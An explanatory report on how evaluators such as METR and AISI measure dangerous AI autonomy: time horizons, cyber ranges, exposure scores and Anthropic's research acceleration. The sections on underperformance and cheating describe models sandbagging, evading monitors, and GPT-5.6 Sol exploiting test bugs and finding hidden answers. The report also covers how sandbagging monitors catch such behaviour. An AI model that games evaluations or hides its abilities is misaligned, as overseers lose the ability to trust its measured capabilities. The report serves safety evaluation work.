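The length of a cyber horizon depends heavily on how much computing the evaluator allows. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what these models could do for an attacker who pays for more tokens.

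AISI also runs agents in cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a whole attack. *The Last Ones* has 32 steps and imitates an attack on a company, while *Cooling Tower* has seven and imitates one on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose by a similar amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by the same factor, and the researchers saw no plateau. In the May results, Mythos Preview completed *The Last Ones* in six of ten attempts and *Cooling Tower* in three of ten.

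Those two ranges were difficult tests for only a few months. On December 2, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. That range simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warned this month, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation.

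A range meets the first two conditions for a warning measure better than a set of short hacking tasks, because the agent has to plan an attack and carry it through. But AISI had only two ranges in May, too few to calculate a horizon. AISI therefore needs the task suite to measure the trend and the ranges to test agents more realistically.

### What a horizon leaves out

A horizon measures what an agent can do when asked, not whether it would cause harm on its own initiative. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and said that capability was still the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control. An agent that can't carry out a harmful plan isn't dangerous, whatever its goals, so there is good reason to ignore willingness while horizons are short. That reason weakens as horizons grow, and METR said it expected alignment to matter more in future.

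METR has since broadened its approach. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it no longer treats capability as enough and recommends that assessors also examine incidents inside the company, whether training might have hidden evidence of worse behaviour, and whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.

Benchmark tasks also leave out most of what makes crime difficult. AISI's ranges in May had no defenders, and the agent began with access to the network. In METR's tasks, an agent doesn't have to earn money, open a bank account or persuade a suspicious employee. It also rarely needs the kind of judgement that agents lacked when METR asked them to design evaluations.

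The evaluators reply that these omissions make the test a safer upper bound. If an agent can't complete a 20-hour task when nobody is trying to stop it, it will probably do worse when somebody is. METR explicitly treated its benchmark results as a rough upper bound on agents' real-world abilities. AISI responded to the lack of defenders by starting work on ranges with active defences.

This reply is convincing for a plan that needs long, careful work, such as rogue replication, but less so for attacks that someone can repeat. The agent from the earlier examples, with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, completes only 8% of 64-hour tasks. If a criminal used it against 100 companies, each of which would take an expert 64 hours to break into, he could expect to get into about eight. Defenders might notice the first attempts and warn the others, but he doesn't need a success rate anywhere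 near 50%.

A horizon at 1% success would be more relevant for such attacks. By METR's formula, this agent's would be about 800 hours. That figure can't be trusted, because it is far longer than the tasks in any suite, but it shows that a four-hour horizon at 50% success rules out little.

Leaving out money can also make a horizon too short. The same model got further on the ranges with more computing, so a government or a large criminal group could get more out of a model than evaluators did. METR checks for this by plotting success against the number of tokens. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, and METR allowed it 32 million. AISI's later results suggest that newer models make better use of large token budgets, so evaluators have to repeat the check for each model.

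### Underperformance, cheating and saturated suites

A model might fail tasks on purpose if it recognises a test and its training rewarded hiding its abilities. Evaluators call this sandbagging. It would completely undermine the fourth condition, because the model would be dangerous despite its low measured horizon.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks METR used for GPT-5. It had an AI system read the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and it asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances about how it had trained and tested the model. METR used both checks again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It found no sign in 81 transcripts that the model had considered underperforming. The AI monitor flagged seven runs, but people who read them judged all seven to be false alarms.

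The monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier test, and METR didn't verify OpenAI's assurances. METR had better evidence against sandbagging, because the horizon fitted the long-term trend, other benchmarks and what OpenAI expected from the amount of computing it had used. A sandbagging model would have had to lower all of its scores by consistent amounts.

METR also argued that a model with such low reliability on long tasks would struggle to deceive its evaluators. That argument is partly circular, since a sandbagging model would fake low reliability. It will also weaken with time. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) reports that models with longer horizons are better at evading monitors, although they are also better monitors.

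Cheating has already caused more problems for measurement than sandbagging. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. It exploited bugs in the test environment and found hidden answers. The table shows the model's 50% time horizon under three ways of treating the runs in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
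|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the suite to measure |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, though evaluators of dangerous autonomy should also care about a model's ability to get around the rules. Excluding these runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

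METR decided that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. So, ten months after GPT-5, it couldn't use GPT-5.6 Sol's own horizon to assess whether the model could fully automate AI research. It judged that the model couldn't, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

A saturated suite, in which agents complete nearly all of the longest tasks, causes the same difficulty even without cheating. METR has responded by building longer tasks, but this takes time and money. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of expert work, and agents might become able to complete the tasks before the timing was finished. Horizons are still useful for showing that agents have improved, but they have become much less useful for proving that agents are not yet dangerous, which is how METR used them in 2025.

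### What exposure scores add

Exposure scores are better suited to identifying where people are likely to give AI work than to tracking dangerous autonomy. Where people give AI work matters for dangers that require little autonomy but a lot of access.

Suppose that 10,000 companies let agents built on the same model approve suppliers' invoices. A clerk needs five minutes to approve one, so almost any current agent has a long enough time horizon for the task. If the model misreads one common format, all of the companies could start paying the wrong amounts on the same day. An error that would be a nuisance at one company could then leave thousands of suppliers short of cash. The harm would be just as bad if someone had caused the error by tampering with the model.

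The agent's horizon is the same in both cases. To estimate the harm, we need to know how many companies use the model, what it can do without approval, and how soon somebody would notice. An exposure index gives a first indication of where to look, because clerical work scores high. It could also help identify dependence. If most of a payroll office's tasks are exposed and the firm has stopped training people to do them, its managers may keep a faulty system running because nobody can take over.

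Companies will probably delegate first in occupations with high exposure scores, since Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's ratings of how much work agents could take over rank occupations in nearly the same order. But an exposure score can't replace records of what companies do, and it doesn't measure what an AI system is permitted to do. A chatbot that drafts a payment instruction and an agent that sends the money could both halve the time a clerk spends on the task and get the same label, but a mistake by the agent is much harder to undo.

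Exposure was already broad in 2023 because a chatbot can help a little with almost any work that involves text, but agents at the time could do very little alone. Broad exposure is therefore not a sign of danger in itself, since an AI system can be useful in every occupation without being close to acting independently in all of them.

The reverse case is more worrying, because an AI system could be dangerous while its exposure score stayed low. Suppose that AI researchers are one worker in 2,000, and that a company builds a system that can do all of their work and nothing else. The average exposure of the labour force would rise by at most 0.0005, too little to notice, yet the system might design much more powerful successors. Broad exposure is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for dangerous autonomy, though it is a reason to expect that a failure would spread widely.

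### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

An evaluator can study AI research directly to learn whether AI is already accelerating it. METR staff did this at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They examined test results for released and unreleased models, the amount of computing used for training, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's own list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also includes forecasts for a future model and Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff.

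METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

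This estimate has some of the same weaknesses as a time horizon, because both depend on tasks with clear answers. Its main advantage is that it includes models the public hasn't seen. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. The third condition for a warning measure is that it rises before the danger arrives. Companies use their newest models in their own research before releasing them, so a chart of public models can rise too late to warn of danger from that use.

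Faster progress could have causes other than AI. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. It thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material. It also warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who saw all of it might disagree with METR.

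The assessment was still a large improvement on what Anthropic had offered earlier in the year. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, how its questions were asked, and METR's earlier finding that developers misjudge how much AI helps them.

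### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models improve, has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect that its models are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automated research is the cause, rather than more computing or other inputs.

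Anthropic and METR disagreed about how close the company was to the threshold. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain and described a speedup of more than a factor of two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

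In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the evidence showed that the company already had. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

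Unlike a time horizon, a threshold of this kind covers expected progress, so it can warn people before the progress happens. But it's hard to apply precisely. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a company could honestly claim to be above or below two.

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Models improve because companies use more computing for training and because researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress, and growth in computing doesn't change, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

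½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Finding better methods also takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. In a simple model where both matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. Tripling that rate with no extra computing for experiments would require researchers to get 3² = 9 times as much done. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

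This is close to METR's 2025 threshold for dangerous automation of AI research, which is a speed-up of more than ten times. If Cotra is right, Anthropic may be near the level that METR had hoped to rule out with a 20-hour horizon. She calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends on the assumption that the two inputs matter equally. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but such self-reports have been wrong before.

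Anthropic's two conditions include neither a time horizon nor an exposure score, though benchmarks are used as evidence about the rate of progress. A time horizon can help evaluators judge whether a model meets a threshold for AI self-improvement, but METR had no reliable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol when it judged that the model didn't meet the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

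### Direct measures of automated research

METR's visit covered one company for eleven weeks. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics that companies could track continuously, with governments collecting the more sensitive ones in confidence. They argue that benchmarks don't show how much research AI actually does or whether people can still supervise it.

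Some of Chan and colleagues' metrics measure the amount of automation. Companies could record how many researchers they employ, how they divide computing between uses, how researchers spend their time, and what share of the research budget goes to capital such as computers rather than to pay. Each of these metrics can mislead. The capital share rises if AI replaces researchers, but also if a company buys more chips for a larger training run. Headcount might fall because AI does the work, or rise because each researcher has become more productive. They therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If headcount stays flat while researchers spend less time writing code and more time checking agents' code, automation is a likely explanation.

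Other metrics measure oversight. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much supervision AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, for example by giving people more time to check work, or widen it by producing more than they can read. To track the gap, companies would record which high-stakes decisions they make with AI, what their agents have permission to do, how many errors get past reviewers, and how often AI systems try to undermine the people in charge.

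METR's evidence at Anthropic overlaps with the first group, since it included surveys and data on staffing and computing. The oversight metrics cover things that neither time horizons nor exposure scores measure, such as what an agent is permitted to do. If a company restricts those permissions, the risk of sabotage could fall even while the agent's time horizon doubles. The risk could also rise with no change in the horizon if the company lets the agent change the code that trains the next model.

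Lists of permissions would also make exposure scores more useful outside AI companies. A rater can say only that AI could speed up invoice approval, but a list would show which firms let an agent approve invoices and up to what amount. Chan and colleagues consider such lists one of the easiest metrics for AI companies to start with. Counting the errors that reviewers missed is harder, because somebody has to review the finished work again, more carefully.
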